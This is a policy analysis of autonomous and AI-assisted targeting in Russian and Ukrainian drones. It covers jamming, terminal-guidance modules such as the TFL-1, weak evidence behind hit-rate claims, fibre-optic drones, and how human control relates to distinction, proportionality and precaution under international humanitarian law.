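# Autonomous targeting in the Russia–Ukraine war and what it means for international limits on autonomous weapons

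## How drones find and hit targets, and what the law requires

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without human action after a person has activated it. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Meanwhile, the components of a simple version have become widely available: small cameras, cheap computers, and open-source machine vision (software that finds, classifies or follows objects in camera images). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, engineers on both sides have been putting these components into drones.

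Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot some kilometres away watches video from the drone's camera and flies the drone, with its explosive charge, into the target. This depends on radio, and both armies have become very good at electronic warfare, or jamming, which uses radio interference to cut a drone's control link, video link or satellite navigation. Much of the autonomy in this war began as a way to work around a broken link, which is why it arrived one function at a time.

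### The scale of drone use

Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that drew on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The defence ministry's procurement agency took delivery of almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 (Powers 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*).

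FPV drones make up most of the total. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates Ukraine's output this year at 8 to 9 million, excluding bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors. His estimate appears in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, along with a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia intends to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026. All of these figures, including the one for Russia, come from the Ukrainian side.

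Most figures for what the drones achieve also come from Ukrainian sources. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in October 2026 that its drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, also gives the General Staff's count for September, which attributes to drones 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded, or about 70%. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) reported in June that drones cause more than 90% of Russian losses. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov gave a figure of 95% in September, but for strikes rather than casualties.

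The 70% figure is the most reliable because it comes with both a numerator and a denominator, but it may still be too high. Drone crews record their hits on video, officials verify the footage, and units earn points they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. Mortar crews often have neither a camera nor a similar incentive to document casualties.

Ukraine is short of soldiers. Some units are at half strength along a front of 1,250 kilometres, commanders and analysts told the Associated Press in *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (ABC News, 2026). Fedorov said in March that about 2 million men were evading service and about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. An ordinary FPV drone needs a skilled pilot for every flight. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard argued in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet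 but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once if software did the flying. Autonomous features also shorten training, and CSIS estimates that learning to use a drone equipped with them takes between half an hour and a day.

### From launch to impact

An attack usually begins with reconnaissance drones, which watch the front and send video to a battalion or brigade commander in a command post. When something worth hitting appears, an FPV crew gets the order to launch. The pilot flies towards the place (navigation), looks for the target in the camera picture (search), works out what the object is (identification) and commits to attacking that particular vehicle or person (selection). The final approach and impact follow.

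Identifying a target and selecting it are separate judgements, though a good pilot makes both in one glance. The pilot identifies an object by recognising it as a truck, and selects it by deciding to destroy that truck now and leave the one behind it alone. Software can recognise trucks without being given the authority to choose which ones to attack.

Millions of drones are used each year, but the results per drone are modest, partly because FPV drones are hard to fly. The pilot controls height, tilt and rotation by hand, and the delay between camera and screen can reach two to three seconds, so a moving vehicle may no longer be where the screen shows it. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15%, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. A former FPV team member, writing in War on the Rocks, puts the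 rate at 20 to 30% after counting missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Most of that team's sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit.

### What jamming does to each step

A radio receiver picks up the strongest signal on its frequency, so a jammer can drown out the link between a drone and its pilot. Calibre Defence's *The view from a fibre optic FPV* compares the healthy link to country music playing a few hundred metres away, and jamming to a much louder speaker playing death metal beside it. A jammer near the drone drowns out the pilot's commands, while one near the pilot drowns out the returning video.

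Jamming disrupts satellite navigation in the same way. *From An Engineering Perspective*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, explains that a jammer transmits in the satellites' frequency band at much higher power. Satellite signals are easy to overpower because they are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground. Losing satellite navigation matters far less to FPV pilots, who steer by video, than to long-range drones, which must cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

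| Step | What it relies on | What jamming does |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Control and video links over a very short distance | Little, as the pilot is close by |
| Navigation | Both links; on long flights, satellite navigation | The drone drifts, crashes or loses its position |
| Search | Video link | The picture breaks up or vanishes |
| Identification | Video of decent quality | The pilot must judge from a poor image |
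| Selection | Video to decide, control link to act | The decision cannot reach the drone |
| Final approach | Both links, with a jammer often at the target | The drone misses or falls short |
| Impact | No link | Nothing |

The link between pilot and drone is most vulnerable on the final approach. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, CSIS reports. As the drone nears its target, it gets closer to the jammer but not to the pilot, so the interference overwhelms the pilot's signal just when steering matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Ukrainian crews even lose drones to Ukrainian jamming, a problem that Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, raised with the CSIS researchers.

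Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which the link to a Ukrainian drone drops several times early in the flight. The drone carried terminal guidance, software that steers it through the last stretch to a target a person has already marked. Short-range jamming is little use against it because the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammed area.

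### What the software does and what the person does

Asking whether a drone is autonomous is therefore a poor question, since two drones with identical hardware could automate different parts of an attack. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) take up an older suggestion to describe functions, rather than vehicles, as autonomous, and they examine each phase of an attack. They argue that software that tracks a target a human has identified is much less troubling than software that finds the target and hands the tracking to a human.

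The functions also differ in difficulty. To follow a marked truck, software has to find the same patch of pixels in each new frame, but it doesn't have to identify the patch as a truck. To navigate without satellites, it compares the ground below with stored images. Choosing a target is much harder, because the software must detect the object, classify it correctly, and distinguish it from decoys, wrecks and vehicles that don't belong to the enemy. A National Guard programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target fills only a few pixels. Navigation and final approach therefore moved to software early, while target selection lagged behind.

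Policy debates distinguish three levels of human involvement. Under human approval, often called "human in the loop", a person selects or confirms each target before the attack. A pilot who marks a truck on the screen and lets the drone fly the last stretch alone has approved the target, even if the link fails a second later. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the machine attacks unless a person watching it intervenes, as missile-defence systems can do. At the third level, nobody has a role after launch. Some anti-radiation missiles, an old example, search an area and dive on whatever radar they detect. The crew chooses the area and the type of target but never sees the particular radar.

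The United States Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation, even if an operator can supervise and override it. According to Lundgren and Wood, the wording that the Geneva experts agreed in 2026 for lethal systems largely follows the American text. Under these definitions, a terminal-guidance drone is not autonomous if its pilot picked the target. Lundgren and Wood consider the definitions too broad for most purposes because they include missile interceptors and even landmines.

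Jamming makes human supervision especially unreliable for drones. The supervisor of a ship's gun sits next to it, but the supervisor of a drone depends on a radio link that the enemy is trying to cut. If the link fails, the supervisor can no longer stop the attack, so a person who was "on the loop" is now "out of the loop" unless the drone was designed to abort when it loses contact. Human approval is less vulnerable to jamming because the person has already made the decision when the link is lost.

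CSIS found that in 2024 no weapons on the battlefield were fully autonomous and people made the decisions to attack. The developers and analysts whom Euromaidan Press interviewed in spring 2026 still thought nobody had a reliable weapon that could find and identify a target, decide to attack it and carry out the attack by itself. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said Russian operators still had to set the target, which the drone could then pursue. These judgements predate the fatal strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 by a drone that picked its own final target.

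### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons whether or not states agree on a special rule for autonomy. The main treaty governing attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected from attack. Machines have difficulty applying these rules, and the war has made it harder. Firsov recalls Russian assault groups of 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war and says they now number two to four. A drone's target is therefore less often a tank, which has a distinctive outline, and more often a few people on foot. Lundgren and Wood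 note that machine methods are generally more reliable at identifying vehicles and other platforms than at judging whether a person is a combatant.

A human pilot does not guarantee distinction either. The Institute for the Study of War has concluded that Russian forces have made a deliberate practice of using FPV drones against mainly civilian targets just behind the front. Pilots in such attacks can see their targets on screen. Requiring human approval ensures that a person makes the decision to strike, but that decision can still be a crime.

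Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, and a camera can't capture everything needed to compare them. It may show a car parked near the target, but not how much the target matters to that day's operation. Proportionality is easy to assess when a small charge is used against a lone vehicle in an empty field, but much harder when the vehicle is next to a fuel pump in a town. A commander who releases a drone to search for targets has to make the assessment before knowing which situation the drone will encounter.

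The rule of precaution in Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Once a drone loses its link, nobody can call it back. For a final approach of a few seconds, that is no worse than firing an artillery shell, which can't be recalled either, and it may be better than letting a jammed drone fall at random with a live charge. But a drone that searches on its own for twenty minutes can encounter an ambulance or surrendering soldiers that were not there when its crew released it. On this view, how much time passes and how large an area the drone can cover between the last human decision and the impact matter more than how the drone is classified.

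Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish the result. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field could not lawfully pass this review, because nobody could establish beforehand what it would do. The drones in Ukraine raise a milder version of the problem. Their makers repeatedly retrain the recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, and Article 36 does not specify when an update creates a new weapon.

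Ukraine and Russia are both parties to the Protocol, which the Soviet Union ratified in 1989 and Ukraine in 1990. More than 170 states have joined. The United States, whose companies supply drones to Ukraine, has signed but never ratified it. The United States is still bound by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, because they are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. It is disputed whether customary law includes the duty to review new weapons, though the United States reviews its own under its own rules. Drone manufacturers are not parties to the Protocol, so Article 36 affects them only through the governments that buy their drones.

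## Guidance modules that finish the attack after the link is lost

Jamming does the most damage in the last few hundred metres of an FPV attack, and Ukrainian companies were quick to sell software for that stretch. Terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, usually comes as a small computer module, often with its own camera, that manufacturers build into their drones. The main example here is the TFL-1 from The Fourth Law, a company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk founded in Kyiv in 2023. He had previously founded Petcube, a pet camera company.

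### From the pilot's mark to the impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot steers the drone by hand towards an old car that an employee is driving down a dirt road. He selects the car on his monitor, a red flash confirms the lock, and he lets go of the control stick. The drone then flies itself to the car. In combat it would carry explosives.

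The Fourth Law showed CSIS the same step in more detail. The pilot put a moving truck inside a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then located the truck in each new frame while another flew the drone, making the constant small corrections an FPV drone needs. A neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline as it moved. The camera, computer and motors are all on board, so if the radio link fails a second after the pilot flips the switch, the pilot loses the picture but the drone continues toward the truck.

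*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) compares the guidance module to an aircraft's autopilot. The module sits beside the drone's ordinary flight electronics instead of replacing them. Engineers have to tune it to each type of drone, so crews can't swap modules between models in the field.

The TFL-1 takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises Le Monde's reporting from November 2025. It takes over just beyond the range of the portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment.

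The link still has to last until the pilot has marked a target. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than near the targets, so crews struggled to keep contact with drones at launch. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used modules, partly solves this with a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed strip. The pilot resumes the search on the far side. Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem by sending the signals down a cable.

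A third product, ZIR, also takes over part of the search, using software that finds candidate targets by itself, including infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars. In a case study, CSIS gives ZIR's range as one kilometre for detecting and locking on to targets and up to three kilometres for flying without the operator, but reports no combat results.

### Following pixels and recognising objects

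The simplest trackers match the marked patch of pixels from frame to frame by its contrast, which takes no training data and little computing power. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* notes that ordinary digital cameras have kept moving subjects in focus in much the same way for years.

The method can fail when the patch changes. When a truck drives into the shadow of a treeline, it becomes darker, its edges blur into the background and branches cover part of it, so the closest match in the next frame may be a bush. Footage from January 2024 seems to show this kind of failure in a Russian Lancet, a larger attack drone, which locked onto an armoured vehicle but veered off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

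Recognition instead uses a neural network trained on many labelled pictures of trucks. The network responds to the features that trucks share, so it can find the truck again when the truck comes back into the light, even though few of its pixels are the same. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that recognition was among the biggest changes in The Fourth Law's software, and that it lets a drone stay locked on vehicles passing through shadow and soldiers in tree cover. Velhan reports that the TFL-1 has manual and AI modes, plus a neural-network mode for armoured targets.

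Recognition needs more computing power, and the extra components raise the price of a drone that flies only once. Kostiuk and colleagues found that simpler machine vision still works better than more complex AI for the final approach because it is faster and cheaper, and that VGI-9 relies mainly on it. Recognition software that looks for "a truck" may also switch to a similar truck driving alongside, which a pixel tracker might not do.

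Neither method checks whether the pilot chose the right target. Kate Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the available software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had found a way to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She said this was partly because most of the footage used to build the software comes from cheap analogue cameras.

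### From commercial parts to the front

Very little of this began as military technology. Skydio, an American drone maker, developed object tracking in 2014 so that consumer drones could film athletes. Much of Ukraine's visual AI builds on free software such as YOLOv8, an object detector released in January 2023. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once" because the network finds all the objects in a picture in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video on a small computer. Sources told Euromaidan Press that most developers run their models on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists.

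According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), both sides were working on drones with machine vision by mid-2023, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated theirs in March 2024. An expert analysis that Breaking Defense covered in 2024 suggested that neither side's target tracking worked well enough for war. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features that year, about 0.5% of the 2 million it built.

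The Fourth Law's module took nearly two years to develop, and most of the ingredients were on sale or free to download when the company started. CSIS described the module in March 2025 as already in serial production and in use at the front. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands the 58th Brigade, dates his pilots' use of it to the same month, dev.ua reported. The company first disclosed the module, the TFL-1, publicly in July 2025, when it announced its first investors (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding*).

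The module then spread faster. In September 2025 the drone maker Vyriy began mass production of an FPV drone with the module as standard. The drone was priced at $448, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. By November about 20 brigades were using the TFL-1. In April 2026 the authorities approved another manufacturer's drone with the module. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) says this opened the way to large state orders. In December 2026 The Fourth Law merged with Odd Systems, Azhnyuk's camera company. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that more than 70 military units now use their autonomy systems, and that the two companies' cameras and modules are on hundreds of thousands of drones from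 over 200 manufacturers.

That last number includes plain cameras as well as guidance modules, so the count of guided drones must be lower. Even the full number is small compared with the 8 to 9 million FPV drones that Ukraine is thought to have built this year. Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months. His company's products evidently did not reach that many drones, but it has many competitors. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has rolled out dozens of such systems.

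The TFL-1 costs roughly $70 according to the Kyiv Independent and $50 to $100 according to CSIS and Le Monde, so price has not been the obstacle. The manufacturer says the module adds 10% to the cost of a drone, which would be only about $45 on a $448 model. Either the company is rounding the percentage down or bulk buyers pay less.

### What the hit rates measure

The most widely repeated figure is a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 80%. Azhnyuk gave it to the Kyiv Independent in autumn 2025 as a preliminary result from one brigade, without the number of flights, the period or the types of target. In September he had made a looser public claim, that the TFL-1 made strikes two to four times as effective, and razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* still repeated that range in July 2026.

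CSIS gives the other widely quoted estimate, that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. It summarises this as three to four times the chance of a hit, but the ranges allow for as much as an eightfold gain, from 10% to 80%. The figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, some of whom sell these products, and CSIS does not tie them to a logged set of flights. The gain also depends on the pilot. The same study credits very skilled pilots with a success rate of 30 to 50%, so a rate of 70 to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high for them.

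Bondar has become wary of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. She told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was driving much of it, because companies need something to set them apart.

Velhan's summary of Le Monde gives results from small numbers of launches by two units that bought the TFL-1. One front-line unit was sceptical at first, but hit the target with all of its first 10 launches and ordered 30 more. The 412th Nemesis Brigade bought 100 modules, and a pilot there said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

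Trials of 10 and 20 flights are too small to give precise hit rates. A module with a true hit rate of 70% would score ten out of ten about once in 35 such runs, so the perfect run is good evidence that the module works but poor evidence of its exact hit rate. Ten hits in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 73%. The TFL-1's 50% hit rate in the Nemesis flights was better than the 20% that Azhnyuk gives for ordinary drones and worse than the 80% he gives for his own, but those flights may not have been typical because the crews were new to the system.

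None of these figures makes clear which launches count. Terminal guidance can only help after a drone has reached its target area with a working link and its pilot has found something to hit. If weather, faults or jamming stopped three in ten drones before that point, even a module that never missed would hit on only 70% of launches. An 80% hit rate is therefore much easier to believe per lock-on than per launch, since the latter would require at least 80% of drones to reach lock-on.

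A hit also does not always destroy the target. Operators told CSIS that the drones strike within a "reasonable" radius, so a tank will probably be hit, but not necessarily where its armour is thin. Neither Azhnyuk nor CSIS describes a fair comparison, in which the same crews would fly drones with and without the module against the same mix of targets in the same weeks. Some of the gain could therefore come from commanders giving the new drones to their best pilots or saving them for vehicles on open roads.

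### Why units buy them anyway

The expected cost of a hit, which is the price of one drone divided by the hit rate, helps explain why brigades order the modules on so little evidence. The figures below are illustrative and based on a $500 drone and a $70 module.

| Case | Price per drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | $500 | 20% | 5 | $2,500 |
| Module, at the maker's rate | $570 | 80% | 1.25 | $712.50 |
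| Module, at the Nemesis pilot's rate | $570 | 50% | 2 | $1,140 |

On these assumptions, the module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 20% to 22.8%, so a commander could justify buying it even if it fell far short of the seller's claims. The case is weaker for an expert crew that already hits half the time, because it spends $1,000 per hit without the module and would need to reach 57% to break even.

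The calculation leaves out, among other things, the crew's time and the risk they run on each launch, both of which favour the module. The Fourth Law's own drone for night flying, with a thermal camera and the TFL-1, costs 48,000 hryvnias (about $1,000), according to razomua.media, so the camera adds far more to the price than the guidance does. Hits with guided drones also earn extra points in the scheme that units use to obtain equipment, which gives soldiers another reason to like them.

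### Failures at the front

Soldiers and engineers have been much less enthusiastic about these modules than one would expect from the sales figures. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". According to the Institute for the Study of War, the manufacturer complained that crews struggled to bring the drones within range of a target, that the software had trouble with moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. The institute concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale as of June 2025, and noted that both had turned to fibre-optic drones in the meantime.

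A critic quoted in *Forbes* (2025), Euromaidan Press' summary of an article in the American magazine, said that targets were especially hard to acquire in summer. He thought the feature was most promising against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. Oleksii Babenko, the head of Vyriy, was among the manufacturers who acknowledged limitations in that March article. Six months later he was building the TFL-1 into his company's main drone and calling AI target detection "a truly effective strike tool". By then he had a product to sell, but he had also had six months to test it.

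In 2026 the complaints are mostly about finding targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in the spring that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, including Russian tanks in open fields. He thought this would improve with time. The Russian FPV designer Dmitry Kuzyakin argued in Life.ru's *Танк в кустах — тупик для робота* (November 2026) that AI still can't replace an experienced operator in searching for camouflaged equipment, because a person can infer a hidden vehicle from indirect signs.

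These failures matter less for the TFL-1 than they would for a drone that searches for targets alone, because the TFL-1's pilot does the searching. It is harder to establish whether the older complaint, that the lock does not hold on a moving target, still applied in 2026. NPR's reporter watched a TFL-1 follow a moving car, but that was a company demonstration on a dirt road. The module's spread from about 20 brigades to more than 70 units in a year suggests that crews find it useful, since they would probably have stopped ordering it if it kept flying into bushes. This evidence is indirect, and the latest count comes from The Fourth Law itself.

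More expensive systems have also had problems. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) follows a Ukrainian crew with the HX-2, a complete drone from the German company Helsing. Its software proposes a target, and once the pilot confirms it, the drone flies on autonomously. During the reporter's visit, the motor at first failed to start, the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station, and clouds forced the crew to abort the test. On the next flight, in better weather, the crew hit a truck. The commander said that the HX-2 remained vulnerable to electronic warfare and could not detect whether a target had already been destroyed. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the drone's hit rate, and said that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. The unit's senior sergeant said that an older Helsing model had started badly but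 now hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk.

Helsing's case makes the 80% success rate claimed for a $70 module look optimistic, though the two drones fly different missions over different distances. A rate of around half seems more realistic in practice, since both the Helsing unit and the Nemesis pilot reported it. That would still be several times the 10 to 15% that operators gave CSIS for most cheap FPV missions.

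### What the pilot can no longer do

With a module like the TFL-1, the pilot decides which object to attack and when to hand over control. The company's head of testing told NPR that humans select the target, and in July DroneXL (2026) made the same point about another manufacturer's drone fitted with the module.

After lock-on, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank while the link lasts, and CSIS describes Ukrainian practice in general as allowing operators to override autonomous functions. Once the link fails, the pilot can't correct the drone or call off the attack, and if the video is lost too, the pilot can't see what the drone is doing.

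A drone covers 500 metres in 30 seconds at 60 kilometres an hour, and in 18 seconds at 100. An artillery shell in the air for that long lands roughly where the gun crew aimed it, but a guided drone follows its target. In 30 seconds, a targeted truck can pull up beside a bus, or a soldier beside the truck can raise his hands. A pilot with a working link might see this and turn the drone away, but the module has no function for detecting it. The lock may also shift to something else, in which case the drone hits an object that no person selected.

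A pilot who has lost the video feed cannot see whether an attack has become unlawful, and so cannot act on the duty in Article 57 to cancel it. The duty still applies, but in practice the pilot has to meet it before lock-on, by judging what could change around the target in the next half-minute. That is easy enough on an empty track behind the front but harder in a village where people still live.

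A longer lock range protects the attack from jamming by moving the pilot's last look further from the target, but it makes the pilot's judgement worse in two ways. At ZIR's stated limit of three kilometres, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would be on its own for three minutes. The pilot would also be deciding from a smaller and blurrier image. The manufacturer who complained in 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres was talking about software, but the pilot looks through the same camera.

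Making the drone break off whenever the link fails, as some supervised weapons might, would defeat the purpose of terminal guidance, because jamming would again stop attacks. The remaining safeguards are limits on how far away a pilot may lock onto a target, how clearly the target must appear on the screen, and where crews may use the mode.

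## Fibre-optic drones and navigation by map: other answers to jamming

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link. Other engineers tried to keep the link by replacing radio with a glass cable, or to let long-range drones navigate without satellites. Neither approach needs software that chooses a target. Many units near the front now prefer the cable. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

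### The contest over the radio link

In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers flew ordinary civilian drones, and volunteers taught them to share the video through Google Meet. Electronic warfare against drones followed in 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Ukrainian troops quickly learned to jam the radio frequencies of Russian FPV drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*.

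Crews first responded to jamming by changing how they used radio. A jammer blocks only the frequencies on which it transmits, so crews switched to others until the enemy retuned its jammers. Some links hop between frequencies, which forces a jammer to spread its power over all of them. Crews also raised their antennas and sent up relay drones to extend the signal's range. Both sides kept adapting, and Euromaidan Press found them still doing so in spring 2026.

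Both armies spent heavily in 2024 on jammers to protect vehicles and other valuable equipment, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). By then both were also trying machine vision. Russia introduced it on the Lancet-3 in the second half of 2023, the Institute for the Study of War reports. Ukraine first used AI-guided FPV drones on a large scale in March 2024, according to Viktor Sakharchuk, whose company Twist Robotics develops such systems. He told Euromaidan Press that interest had collapsed by June because another company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and soldiers concluded that the guidance did not work. Russian fibre-optic drones appeared in large numbers that August.

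| Date | New measure | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Both armies deploy jammers against drones | Cheap drones over the front |
| 2023 onwards | Crews change frequencies, raise antennas and fly relay drones | Jammers on the old frequencies; hills |
| Second half of 2023 | Russia fits machine vision to the Lancet-3 | Loss of the link near the target |
| March 2024 | Ukrainian units try AI-guided FPV drones in quantity | Loss of the link near the target |
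| August 2024 | Russia uses fibre-optic drones at scale in Kursk | All radio jamming |
| March 2025 | Ukrainian crews start using the TFL-1 guidance module | Jammers beside the target |
| May 2025 | Russian developers announce serial production of the Tyuvik, which can fly by stored maps | Jamming of satellite navigation |
| 1 June 2025 | Ukraine flies drones over Russian mobile phone networks | Distance from Ukraine |
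| June 2026 | Ukraine describes drones that navigate by map and strike up to 200 km behind the front | Jamming of satellite navigation |

### A drone on a cable

A fibre-optic drone is an FPV drone with a spool of glass fibre, thinner than fishing line, under its frame. The fibre unwinds as the drone flies, so the drone lays it along its path instead of dragging it across fields. Light in the fibre carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's video back. The American TOW anti-tank missile of the Cold War also received its commands through a trailing wire.

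A fibre-optic drone's signal travels as light through a strand of glass, which radio waves do not disturb, so even a more powerful jammer has no effect. Hills do not block the signal either. The pilot keeps a clear picture down to ground level, where radio video tends to break up, and can fly into a shed or under trees. Oleksandr, a team commander in Ukraine's Achilles drone regiment, told the Kyiv Independent that the drones were especially useful in such places.

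Many units carry detectors that pick up the radio signals of approaching drones, but fibre-optic drones send none, so the defender also loses this warning. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, pointed out in RUSI's *Ukraine war* (2024) that the enemy cannot trace the operator by radio either.

The cable spool adds weight, so the drone needs a larger frame, stronger motors and a bigger battery. This makes it slower and less agile than an ordinary FPV drone, and easier for soldiers to shoot down with rifles. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped?* explains that a longer cable means a heavier spool and therefore a smaller warhead. It also lists bad weather and cable damage as weaknesses. If the fibre breaks in flight, the pilot loses the drone. Used fibre also glints in sunlight and can lead the enemy back to the launch site, so crews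 have to keep moving.

The fibre limits range less than one would expect. In April 2025 most of the spools in Oleksandr's team held 10 km of fibre, and 20 km spools were still in testing. By February 2026 the drones could strike at more than 30 km, and one Ukrainian unit had a model that reached about 40 km, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). Two months later, RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) cited cables of up to 50 km.

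Defenders are left with physical means. They fire shotguns, set up radar and acoustic sensors, and hang tunnels of netting over supply roads, although Russian pilots have flown in under the nets.

The pilot of a fibre-optic drone controls it until impact and so has more opportunity to cancel an unlawful attack than with any other answer to jamming. Even so, videos from April 2025 showed Russian fibre-optic drones hitting both civilian and military vehicles in the city of Kostiantynivka.

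### Why Russia was first

Wire-guided weapons are decades old, so either side could have thought of fibre-optic drones. Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows Russia's volunteer drone makers, told the Kyiv Independent that from 2023 prominent Russian military commentators were calling for a breakthrough rather than the earlier aim of matching Ukraine's drones step by step. The first fibre-optic model to reach the front at scale, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, came from a volunteer project founded by the political scientist Aleksey Chadaev.

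Russian engineers had also looked at autonomous targeting, but it was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on every drone. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers worked on fibre in parallel, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. Ukrainian companies put most of their effort into guidance for the last stretch of flight. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting". He runs a technology company and has no obvious reason to understate what AI can do.

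Kursk was a good place to start using fibre-optic drones. After Ukrainian troops crossed into the Russian region in August 2024, they depended on a single supply road from Sumy to Sudzha, and a drone's slowness and clumsiness matter much less when the pilot knows which road the trucks must take. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. Sutea writes that it lost 25% more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, and that fibre-optic drones contributed to that ratio. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because artillery and other drones were also used there.

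Cheap fibre also helped Russia. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in July 2026 that China has more than 60% of the world's capacity to make optical fibre and cooperates with Russia on these drones. But Ukrainian workshops were also buying Chinese spools, some of them ready-made on the shopping site AliExpress, so supply alone can't explain Russia's head start. Russia's centralised production probably mattered more once the design worked, because it could build one good model in large numbers.

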